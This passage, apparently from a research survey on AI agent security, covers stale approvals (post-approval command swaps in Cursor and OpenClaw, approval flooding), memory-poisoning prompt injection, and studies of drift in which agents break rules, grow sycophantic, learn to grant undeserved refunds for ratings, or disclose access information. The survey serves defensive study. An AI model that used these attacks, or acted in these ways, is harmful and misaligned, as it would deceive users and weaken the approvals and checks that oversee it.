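Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied the same problem in agents that operate a web browser. Such an agent looks at a page, spends perhaps ten seconds planning, and then clicks. They define a flaw by two conditions:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Here s_c is the page when the agent checks it, s_u is the page when the agent acts, and a is the action. Bind gives the button or value that the action refers to on a given page. A new background colour would meet only the first condition. If a user says to buy a ticket for at most $600 and the price rises from $500 to $700 during planning, both conditions hold even though the "buy" button hasn't moved.

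The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine pages built for the study and five real websites. All ten failed every test in which a price or other value changed or a time limit ran out. Three resisted changes in layout, such as a pop-up that covers a link, because they select a page element instead of clicking at screen coordinates.

Jiang and colleagues then gave one agent a check that records changes to the page during planning and cancels the action if it finds any. The agent had failed all 14 cases without the check, but with it passed all 14 in ten runs each. A warning in the agent's instructions to watch for page updates made no measurable difference.

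This worked much better than the countermeasures for TOCTOU-Bench, probably because it detects actual changes instead of predicting which plans are risky. It depends on the browser reporting changes, which a remote database might not do. The page can still change in the roughly 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click. Many pages change for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement, so the check can interrupt users unnecessarily.

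### Decisions that last for days or months

When only seconds pass between a security decision and its use, an attacker has to time a change carefully to exploit the gap. Storing the decision makes the gap much longer, and the change that puts the decision out of date may be nobody's fault.

| Stored decision | What someone decided | What may have changed | What should trigger a new decision |
|---|---|---|---|
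| "Always allow" permission | The command was safe for this task | The task, or what the command does | A new task or a wider use of the command |
| Approved tool or configuration | These contents were safe to run | The contents, under the same name | Any change to the contents |
| Access to company data | The person's job required it | The person's job | A change of role or the end of a project |
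| Note that a request was approved | Possibly nothing, or something about a different request | The note now appears to cover the current request | No matching entry in the application's own record of approvals |
| Safety test | This version was acceptable | The model, its instructions or the surrounding software | A new version of any of these |

### Tools that change after approval

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2025-54136). A project could include a file that listed programs for connecting the agent to other software, and Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, report that Cursor stored the approval under the entry's name and ignored later changes to the entry's command.

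An attacker with write access to a shared project could therefore add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor ran the new command whenever the colleague opened the project. The researchers reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. The researchers confirmed that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request. Tenable lists the severity as 7.2 out of 10 and says nobody had exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

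Saving the exact command isn't always enough either. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes a flaw in the agent OpenClaw that let someone get approval to run a script, rewrite the script, and then run the new version with the same command. The entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2026-32921* (2026), classifies this as a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw.

OpenClaw's first fix, on 7 March 2026, protected only some kinds of script. A review the next day found two more unprotected kinds, and a fix on 9 March tied approvals for those to a snapshot of the file. Yet VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.2* describes the same weakness in another way of running scripts. OSV's *CVE-2026-32043* (2026) describes a variant, in versions before 2026.2.25, that let an attacker redirect the command to a different folder after approval. An approval has to cover everything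 that determines what a command does, and developers can easily overlook part of it.

### Approvals tied to exact content

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a system called Agent Step-Up that ties each approval to one action. Its central rule can be simplified as follows:

Run Δ′ only if H(Δ′) = h, t ≤ e, and the approval is unused.

When the user approves an action Δ, the system calculates h = H(Δ), a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the action changes. The user's phone signs h. Δ′ is the action the agent later tries to run, t is the current time, and e is when the approval expires. To stop the swap in OpenClaw, Δ would have to include the script's contents, because the command stayed the same.

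Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten toolkits for building agents and could measure this kind of binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three executed only what the user had approved, one did so partly, and four could execute something else. Five mechanisms let an approval work twice if someone restored the agent's earlier saved state, because the approval had no expiry or single-use number of its own.

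A fingerprint doesn't help if the user misunderstands what they are approving. In one test, an agent had to email a report to the user's boss but added an attacker as a hidden recipient. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which left out the attacker, and all refused when trusted software listed every recipient. A similar display in the invoice example would show the thief's address next to the customer's.

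The models caught 98% of all the attacks in this test with the trusted display, compared with 30% without it. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test materials. No people took part, so the result doesn't show how carefully a busy person would read the list.

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

An "always allow" permission is meant to cover future actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products and concluded that such permissions accumulate, with no systematic way to narrow them.

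Usage data from Claude Code suggests how broad standing permissions become. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands by June 2026. It gives 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules nearly as broad, such as one that allows any Python program. A user who writes such a rule to run one familiar program also approves every Python program the agent may write later.

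In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested permissions that expire when the part of the task that required them ends. In one example, a coding agent needs temporary access to a second file. The system, PORTICO, grants access for that step and withdraws it once the relevant tests pass. Restoring access requires a new event from a trusted source, such as the user's approval or the start of a new subtask. The agent's explanation of why it still needs the file is not enough.

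PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse an expired permission, while an otherwise identical system without expiry allowed all ten. That difference follows almost directly from the design, so it is less informative than the finding that both systems completed the tasks equally well in these small tests. But someone has to specify in advance which files each step needs and what marks when that step ends, which is harder for an open-ended request.

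The same principle applies to people. Suppose an accountant connects a team's shared agent to the payroll files and later moves to the sales department. If the agent keeps using the stored connection, the accountant's new colleagues may get answers based on salaries. The application could check the accountant's current role before each access, or cancel the connection when the role changes. However, Santos-Grueiro notes that withdrawing a permission leaves the earlier context intact, and neither measure would delete any memory or summary the agent had already made from the files.

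### Notes that claim an earlier approval

An agent may also find a note in its memory saying that the user has already approved a request. An attacker could have planted the note, like the approvals planted in Dabirsiaghi's tests of summaries, or a model could have written it by mistake. An application that accepts the note as consent has not made a security decision, because the note is only text in either case.

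Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate model reviews actions instead of the user, has a partial defence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's remarks or tool results. The agent therefore can't influence the review by claiming that the user agreed earlier. Summaries may be a gap in this defence, because Fei and colleagues found that Claude Code inserts them as user messages. Anthropic's article doesn't say whether the reviewer receives them.

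A genuine approval can also mislead the reviewer. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for example because they had approved a similar action before. Anthropic had not found a change to the reviewer's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

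A safer application would check for the approval in a record that the agent can't edit. In the toolkits that Kodathala and colleagues examined, approvals were unsigned values in the agent's saved state, so no outside party could verify who had given them.

### Safety tests of an older version

A company might approve an agent because it performed well in a security test, then keep relying on that result after the supplier updates the model. A test in Anthropic's August 2026 announcement was already out of date in this way. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 720 attacks on each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the equivalent mode of OpenAI's Codex. According to a footnote, OpenAI had released a new version of that mode the week before, which could change the results.

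Software updates can also leave a known flaw in place. An earlier report had found that the agent framework Agno let someone change an action after it was approved, and had listed versions up to 3.0.9 as affected. Kodathala and colleagues repeated the attack on 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, and it still worked. A developer who upgraded to 3.0.10 because it wasn't listed would still have been vulnerable, and only a new test would have revealed this. A second flaw, which let an approved action run twice, was partly fixed by 3.1.3.

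### Asking every time or asking once

An application could avoid relying on old approvals by asking the user before every action. The case for and against doing so rests on four premises:

1. Circumstances change, so a new question is the most direct way to learn whether the user still agrees.
2. Most requests are harmless, so frequent questions use up attention without preventing much harm.
3. People who see many harmless requests stop reading them, which makes their answers weaker evidence of consent.
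4. A standing permission avoids the questions but also covers actions that the user never considered.

If all four are true, neither asking every time nor asking once reliably tells the application what the user wants now.

The evidence for fatigue is fairly strong. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

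Anthropic has an interest in this result because the same test favoured its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Even so, one would expect the decline during sessions if repetition makes people less careful.

Users describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% approved requests by default. However, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to decide each time, which supports asking for permission frequently.

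Unclear approval requests add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do. One harmless-looking request was to run a set-up script, which could contain any code.

An attacker can exploit an approver's fatigue by making an agent send many approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues could test seven approval mechanisms for this, and none limited the number of requests. Five of the toolkits allowed 20 pending requests from a single model turn. Even with Agent Step-Up, which does have limits, flooding succeeded 45–60% of the time against a simulated human approver.

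Rules that users write in advance don't necessarily solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three arrangements in a simulated working day: participants approved every action, let a model handle some of them, or set four standing rules. It reports that the 113 participants blocked fewer excessive actions with rules than with either alternative. Many had set their rules to "ask" and then approved most of the excessive actions themselves. In the group where a model handled some actions, it referred all seven excessive ones to the user, so any that went ahead did so because a person had approved them.

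Expiry and content binding can reduce unnecessary questions by letting a program ask again only when something relevant has changed. How much they help depends on what counts as relevant. Cursor's fix asks again even if only a space has been added, which is safe but gives users another reason to click without reading. Unanswered requests can also go out of date. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that four of five tested programs waited indefinitely for an answer. It recommends cancelling a task's open requests when the task is stopped, so that a late click can't approve anything.

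Automated review spares users most permission questions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores standing permissions broad enough to allow almost any command, but they take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

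## How behaviour drifts as context and memory grow

Behavioural drift is a gradual change in how a model behaves as its context or memory grows, without any change to its weights. An agent that follows a rule on its fifth turn may break it on its twentieth, so a safety test can go out of date even if the supplier has not changed the model.

Other things can look like drift. A model can answer the same request differently on two tries, so one bad answer late in a conversation may be chance. The supplier may also have updated the model between tests. A single poisoned memory changes behaviour too, but it does so as soon as the application retrieves it, and deleting it should undo the change. Drift can instead build up from many items that are each true and harmless on their own.

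To separate drift from chance, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, run two copies of an agent on the same model and let only one of them keep what it learns. Their condition for a loss of safety is:

J(A_K) < J(A₀)

A₀ is the agent before it has learned anything, and A_K is the same agent after K updates to its stored state. J is the expected share of tasks in which the agent follows the task's safety rule.

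### Rules that fade during a conversation

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether agents keep following rules during ordinary work. In 4,416 trials, agents running on 12 models investigated an invented server fault. At turn 2, the agent read a policy file with three requirements, such as including the incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. The user then kept asking the agent to continue, and requested a long report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25.

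Mistral Large 3 showed the clearest decline. The table shows the share of its reports that followed each rule, based on 30 trials per figure.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
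| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points, with extra tool descriptions in the context | 50% | 53% | 37% | 43% | 33% | 20% |

Nobody attacked the agent or asked it to break a rule. A monitor that checked only for the incident number would have found nothing wrong.

The last row comes from a second version of the experiment, in which Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, or about 10,000 tokens. For Mistral, the extra text led the agent to break the rule sooner but made no difference by turn 25. A third version, run on only two other models, replaced those descriptions with neutral text of similar length. The neutral text accounted for 38% of the added failures on Gemini 2.5 Flash and none on Llama 3.3 70B, so the subject of the text seems to matter more than its length. Yet across all the trials, the number of tokens predicted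 failure, while the number of turns did not. Gamage doesn't reconcile the two results. One possible explanation is that most of the extra tokens came from the cloud-tool descriptions.

Gemma 4 31B hardly declined at all. It broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials, and Gamage could not establish why.

The paper's title is broader than its evidence. Gamage recorded results for each rule on only four models, and most of the decline was in compliance with the rule against bullet points. Compliance with three of the five prohibitions never fell below 87% on any of these models. Models didn't always follow requirements either. Qwen 3.5 ended its reports with a required tag less than half the time at every depth.

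Gamage attributes the drift to the policy file getting less of the model's attention as other text accumulates. Imitation of earlier responses could produce a similar pattern. Including the incident number gives the model an example to copy next time, but avoiding bullet points doesn't. Once the agent uses bullet points, the model can copy those too. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations.

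The main limitation is that Gamage tested formatting rules instead of security rules. He chose them because a program can check them exactly and because safety training doesn't reinforce them. He argues that a rule against revealing internal server names has the same structure, but he did not test one. Developers do train models to protect things like passwords, so models may follow rules about them for longer. The agent also received its rules in a file returned by a tool. A company would more likely put them in the developer's instructions, which models learn to give more authority.

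### Safe turn depth and repeated rules

Gamage proposes a measure called safe turn depth, the turn at which compliance with a rule falls to 50%:

safe turn depth = t₁ + (c₁ − 0.5) / (c₁ − c₂) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ is the last tested turn with compliance above 50% and t₂ is the next tested turn. The compliance rates at those turns are c₁ and c₂. For Mistral's bullet-point rule, this gives:

10 + (0.533 − 0.5) / (0.533 − 0.367) × 3 ≈ 10.6 turns

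The name overstates the safety, because an agent at its "safe" depth breaks the rule half the time. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.0 to 16.7 turns. Gamage gives 7.1 turns for Qwen 3.5 and says the figure comes from the trials with extra tool descriptions. But Qwen followed the rule in only 10% of those trials at turn 5, and 7.1 matches the trials without the descriptions.

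Gamage recommends repeating the rules before an agent reaches this depth, or ending the session. Gamage says in the abstract that repetition restores compliance, but the paper includes no test of this.

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) found that repeating the rule before each request recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens. But the application has to store the rules it repeats, and a stored rule can go out of date if the user changes it during the conversation. When the user had replaced a rule and the application kept repeating the old one, models followed the old one in 74.3% of cases. This fell to zero when the application updated its list.

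Constantly reinforcing an instruction may not stop a model from drifting away from it. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal activity at every token to keep it following an instruction, but the effect still weakened over ten turns. When the researchers restated the instruction in every turn, combining the written instruction with the adjustment worked best.

### Tests that found little decline

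Zhu and Yuan's main finding was that models drifted little. They gave seven models from 2026 one lasting rule each, then continued the conversation with requests that made the rule awkward to follow. On average, the models followed the rule and completed the request 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64% to 54%, while the other six models stayed at 88% or above throughout. In a further test of those six with harder rules, compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50.

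When a model broke a rule, Zhu and Yuan asked it to restate the rule in a separate copy of the conversation. The models restated the rule correctly in 70 of 79 cases, so most failures were not due to forgetting. At turn 50, the models could always restate rules about numbers but followed them only 79.2% of the time, and every failure involved counting something within the answer.

Their results may look better than Gamage's because the user stated each rule directly and the conversations contained no long tool results. *SEQUOR* (2026) falls in between. Accuracy declined by up to 12% over 50 turns, even with a single rule to follow, but was still fairly high at the end.

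Long conversations also tend to accumulate rules, which causes more failures even if the model's behaviour doesn't drift. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, however long the conversation, will follow ten independent rules at once only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), the number of active rules grew with each turn, and the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% at turn 1 to 40% at turn 10. The growing number of rules probably explains much of that fall.

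### Persona drift

A model can also drift from the character its developer trained it to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it writes) when it behaved normally and when it played roles such as a ghost or a bard. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for normal behaviour to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A response's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual character.

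In one study, researchers tested models in four kinds of conversation, with other models playing the user. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when helping with coding or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, although no user was trying to get around their safety rules.

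Length alone doesn't explain the drift. The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, but for little of the change from one response to the next. If the model mostly reacts to the current message, a practical question should return it to its usual behaviour.

Models further from the Assistant character were also more likely to give harmful answers, although the correlation was moderate (0.39–0.52) and depended on the role. Models playing a demon were about as far from the Assistant as those playing an angel, but gave more harmful answers. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

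Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, concluded that training ties models only loosely to the Assistant character. They describe drift that arises from the subject of a conversation and drift that a user causes deliberately by escalating in small steps. They also tested a remedy called activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The formula raises any position below τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. Capping activations at several layers reduced harmful responses to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. However, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that limits set using English do not transfer to other languages. The method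 also needs access to a model's internals, which most developers using commercial models don't have.

### Memories that make a model agree

Drift across sessions depends on what the application saves. One well-studied effect is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Jain and Park (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Memory profiles of the user produced the largest increases in agreement, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models reflected the user's viewpoint more closely only when they could infer it accurately from the context.

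*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) compared extracted memories with the full conversations they came from. For each of 598 questions about science, medicine and ethics, the researchers generated an earlier conversation in which a user expressed a plausible error. A model then answered the question with no history, with the whole conversation, or with only the memories that one of three systems had saved. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the user's error.

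| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The first row shows how often answers changed by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similar pattern on the moral questions, where 1.6% of its answers changed with the whole conversation and 40.2% changed with Mem0. The whole conversation contained more text than the memories but had much less effect, so the amount of context can't be the cause.

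Bensal and colleagues blame the way these systems extract memories, which often keeps the user's claim but loses the assistant's correction. When they made the assistant challenge the user's error more strongly, the rate on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% for Zep but only from 43.7% to 42.1% for Mem0. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0 recorded the change of mind and its rate fell to 6.9%.

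The researchers then tried three changes to Mem0, whose rate began at 41.0%. Warning that memories may be opinions reduced the rate to 26.5%, and saving the assistant's messages as well reduced it to 20.3%. Replacing the memories with a summary of the conversation reduced it to 12.8% and slightly improved a separate test of recall. None of these is a complete solution. With the assistant's messages included, Mem0 often recorded the correction as the user's own belief, and the summaries had no way to replace old information.

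Each question in this study followed one short conversation, so the results show the effect of a single addition to memory, not of months of accumulation. They do show that an honest user can cause the effect without an attacker.

Even correct memories can make a model's answers worse. *Memadapter* (2026) tested only accurate memories that were relevant to the task, and accuracy fell from 96.0% to 77.3%. Every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The test cases came from benchmarks designed to expose this problem, so the drop in everyday use is probably smaller. One of those benchmarks, *PersistBench* (2026), includes cases in which the model defers to a user who claims expertise, or flatters the user's view of themselves.

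### Changes in what a model says it believes

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked the question again. In two of the four tasks, another model argued with them for up to ten rounds about moral dilemmas or safety. In the other two, the models read long political texts or researched a political subject online. The table shows how often their stated beliefs changed.

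| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

GPT-5 was the easiest to persuade but barely changed after research. The research agent mostly collected short excerpts, which may be why research had less influence than reading a long text.

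Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied an opinion. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after a debate. They changed in 10.1% after reading and 9.9% after research, even though reading had changed its stated beliefs far more. Some of that 10% may be due to chance, because the main results include no control in which a model repeated the task with nothing in between.

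A change of belief isn't always a fault, since a good argument should sometimes change a model's beliefs. But when the researchers removed the sentences most relevant to a question from the reading material, the shifts did not consistently shrink. This suggests the models were responding to the general slant of the text as well as to particular facts.

The researchers measured beliefs immediately after each task and did not test how long the changes lasted or whether they carried over to later sessions.

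### Agents that learn from their own work

Some agents save lessons from finished tasks and retrieve them for later ones. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B learn from ordinary programming problems for three rounds. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% afterwards, with the lessons in its context. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests it stopped refusing still did not produce harmful code.

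Drift in an agent's memory can include sudden jumps. In another of their experiments, a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds but had become unsafe by round 60. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause. The researchers let seven models collect experience from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful requests. Unsafe behaviour increased for every model on all three benchmarks. To check whether longer prompts were responsible, they replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often five of the models carried out harmful requests in a web browser.

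| Model | Before learning | With experience | With other text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the experience was therefore the main cause. Records of completed tasks show an agent how to act but not when to refuse, and retrieving more of them made GPT-4o less safe. A minority of the new failures occurred because the agent learned the right output format from its experience. It had previously avoided harm in those cases only because it got the format wrong.

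Unsafe behaviour rose early and then levelled off without returning to its starting point. Storing examples of refusals limited the rise, but GPT-4o then completed fewer harmless tasks. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions, which raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

Das and colleagues found similar failures in more recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3. In one example, feedback on an earlier task led an agent to rewrite its operating instructions, and it then disclosed access information that a later task did not require. A copy of the agent that hadn't learned from the earlier task kept the information private. These results are good evidence that learning can cause such failures in these models, but they don't show how common the failures are, because the researchers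 repeatedly adjusted the tasks to find cases where only the learning agent failed.

### When drift becomes a vulnerability

Drift can happen without an attacker, so it isn't obvious that it belongs with security flaws. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. An agent's behaviour changes predictably as its context or memory grows.
2. An attacker can cause the change or wait for it.
3. Some protection depends on the agent's earlier behaviour.

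The evidence for the first premise is mixed. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, experience made every model less safe, so the direction of change was predictable. The timing was much less predictable. Mistral's safe turn depth had a wide margin of error, Gemma barely changed, and the customer-service agent changed suddenly. Most of the models that Zhu and Yuan tested were stable. An attacker may not need good timing, though, because they can repeat a request every few turns until it works.

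The second premise is strongest when the attacker is a user, since anyone who can talk to an agent can usually prolong the conversation. A dishonest customer could also give high ratings for undeserved refunds. An outsider has fewer options. Gamage suggests that an attacker could fill the context by registering extra tools with harmless descriptions, but the effects were inconsistent. At turn 13, the extra descriptions raised the share of reports that broke at least one rule from 33% to 67% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but lowered it from 17% to 7% for GPT-4.1. An attacker could also spread small nudges over many sessions, which would be harder to spot than one false memory.

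The developer determines whether the third premise holds. Suppose the business owner tells her assistant never to send invoices to a new address without asking. Drift can weaken that rule if it exists only as text in the context, but not if the email software checks each address against an approved list.

All three premises can be true of an application that relies on the model alone to enforce a rule. But none of these studies showed an attacker causing drift in a real product and then using it to steal a secret or a payment. Gamage's formatting rules did not guard anything worth stealing, and most of the experiments with learning agents had no attacker.

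Sycophancy in a personal assistant usually fails the second premise, because the person who causes the change is also the one misled. It is therefore more a product fault than a security flaw. In a shared agent, however, it can become cross-user contamination.

### Harmful drift and wanted adaptation

People use memory because they want an assistant to change. In the study by Bensal and colleagues, memories also improved some answers. When the user had been right and the model wrong, memories led the model to correct 38–43% of its wrong answers on science and medicine and 72–87% of those on moral questions. The second range is less certain because the model got few moral questions wrong to begin with. A developer who stopped memories from influencing answers would also lose these corrections.

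*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether an agent knows when to use a memory, limit its influence, update it or ignore it. The right choice can depend on the request. If the owner believes that a herbal remedy cures colds, the agent can use that memory to work out what she means by "order more of my usual remedy", but it should ignore the belief when she asks what cures a cold.

An agent's actions can also drift as it learns its owner's habits. An assistant that learns to write shorter emails because its owner always trims them has adapted to her. If it also stops asking before large payments because she has always said yes, it has removed a check she may have wanted for the one payment that is wrong.

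## Preventing untrusted information from gaining lasting influence

A supplier's email can become a false preference about invoices when the model mistakes a line in the email for the owner's wish and the application saves the result without checking where it came from. Often one company trains the model and another builds the application, so it matters which of them could have prevented the attack.

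### Is the fault in the model or in the application?

To separate the effect of the model from that of the setup around it, Pulipaka and colleagues ran three models in each of three setups, with no added defence. The setups were copies of those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put around their models, each with its own instructions, memory tool and way of presenting an uploaded document. Each write rate below comes from 50 attacks.

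| Model | Attacker's goal | GPT-style setup | Claude-style setup | Gemini-style setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Behavioural | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Agent action | 94% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Behavioural | 98% | 66% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Agent action | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Behavioural | 96% | 68% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Agent action | 100% | 24% | 74% |

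The GPT-5.5 results are the best evidence that the application is to blame. The model's overall write rate was 97% in its own GPT-style setup but only 3% and 1% in the other two. All three models saved the most false memories in the GPT-style setup. That setup presents a document as raw text, and its instructions, unlike the Claude-style ones, contain no explicit warning about planted memories.

The three models behaved differently in the same setup, which is evidence that the vulnerability depends partly on the model. In the Gemini-style setup, the overall write rate was 1% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Gemini. In the permissive GPT-style setup, Sonnet saved fewer agent-action goals than the other two models, though more than half of those attacks on it still succeeded. Pulipaka and colleagues think the difference may reflect Sonnet's safety training.

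The model and the software around it both explain part of Sonnet's lower write rate. With each model in its own setup, Sonnet's overall write rate was 44 percentage points below Gemini's. With both in the GPT-style setup, the gap was 21 points, so roughly half of Sonnet's advantage came from the software. The researchers changed all parts of the setup together, so the experiment can't show which part made the difference. The attack text also used the name of ChatGPT's memory channel, which may have made the attack more effective in the GPT-style setup.

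David C doubts that developers can eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks no repair can rule out the confused deputy problem. He concludes that developers have to do most of the work of guarding against prompt injection. They should therefore assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text, and limit the damage when it does. If an application can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may be a poor use for a language model.

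The weakness may begin in the model, but the developer decides how much harm it can do. A setup that protects one model can fail with another, so a developer who changes models can't assume that the old safeguards still work.

### Telling the model what not to save

*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts memory defences by when they act: before the application saves something, when it retrieves a memory, or just before a memory affects a decision. The simplest way to act before saving is to give the model better instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions of this:

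- **Plain rules** at the end of the developer's instructions tell the model to distrust requests inside documents and not to save anything from them unless the user confirms it.
- **Optimised rules** come from an automated search, in which a second model studied the failures of each draft and rewrote it.
- **Marking** surrounds a document with labels saying that it is untrusted, and adds a reminder after it.
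- **Plain rules with marking** combines the first and third versions.

The researchers then searched for attack wording again, this time with the defences in place. The table shows write rates for behavioural goals under the original attack and then the adapted one.

| Model | No defence | Plain rules | Optimised rules | Marking | Plain rules with marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% → 93.2% | 0% → 2.6% | 69.6% → 84.0% | 16.0% → 26.4% |
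| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% → 90.4% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 1.8% → 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% → 6.6% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% → 98.8% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% → 96.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

(The paper's text gives 21.8% for DeepSeek with the optimised rules and the adapted attack, but the results table has 25.2%.)

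Plain rules stopped every attack on Gemini but did little for four of the other models. The optimised rules seemed close to a complete solution, but when the attack changed, Kimi's write rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. During development, an early version of these rules had similarly handled about 22 of 24 test cases correctly, but only 6 of 24 in a new set with a stronger attack. Further optimisation raised the score to 24 against that attack.

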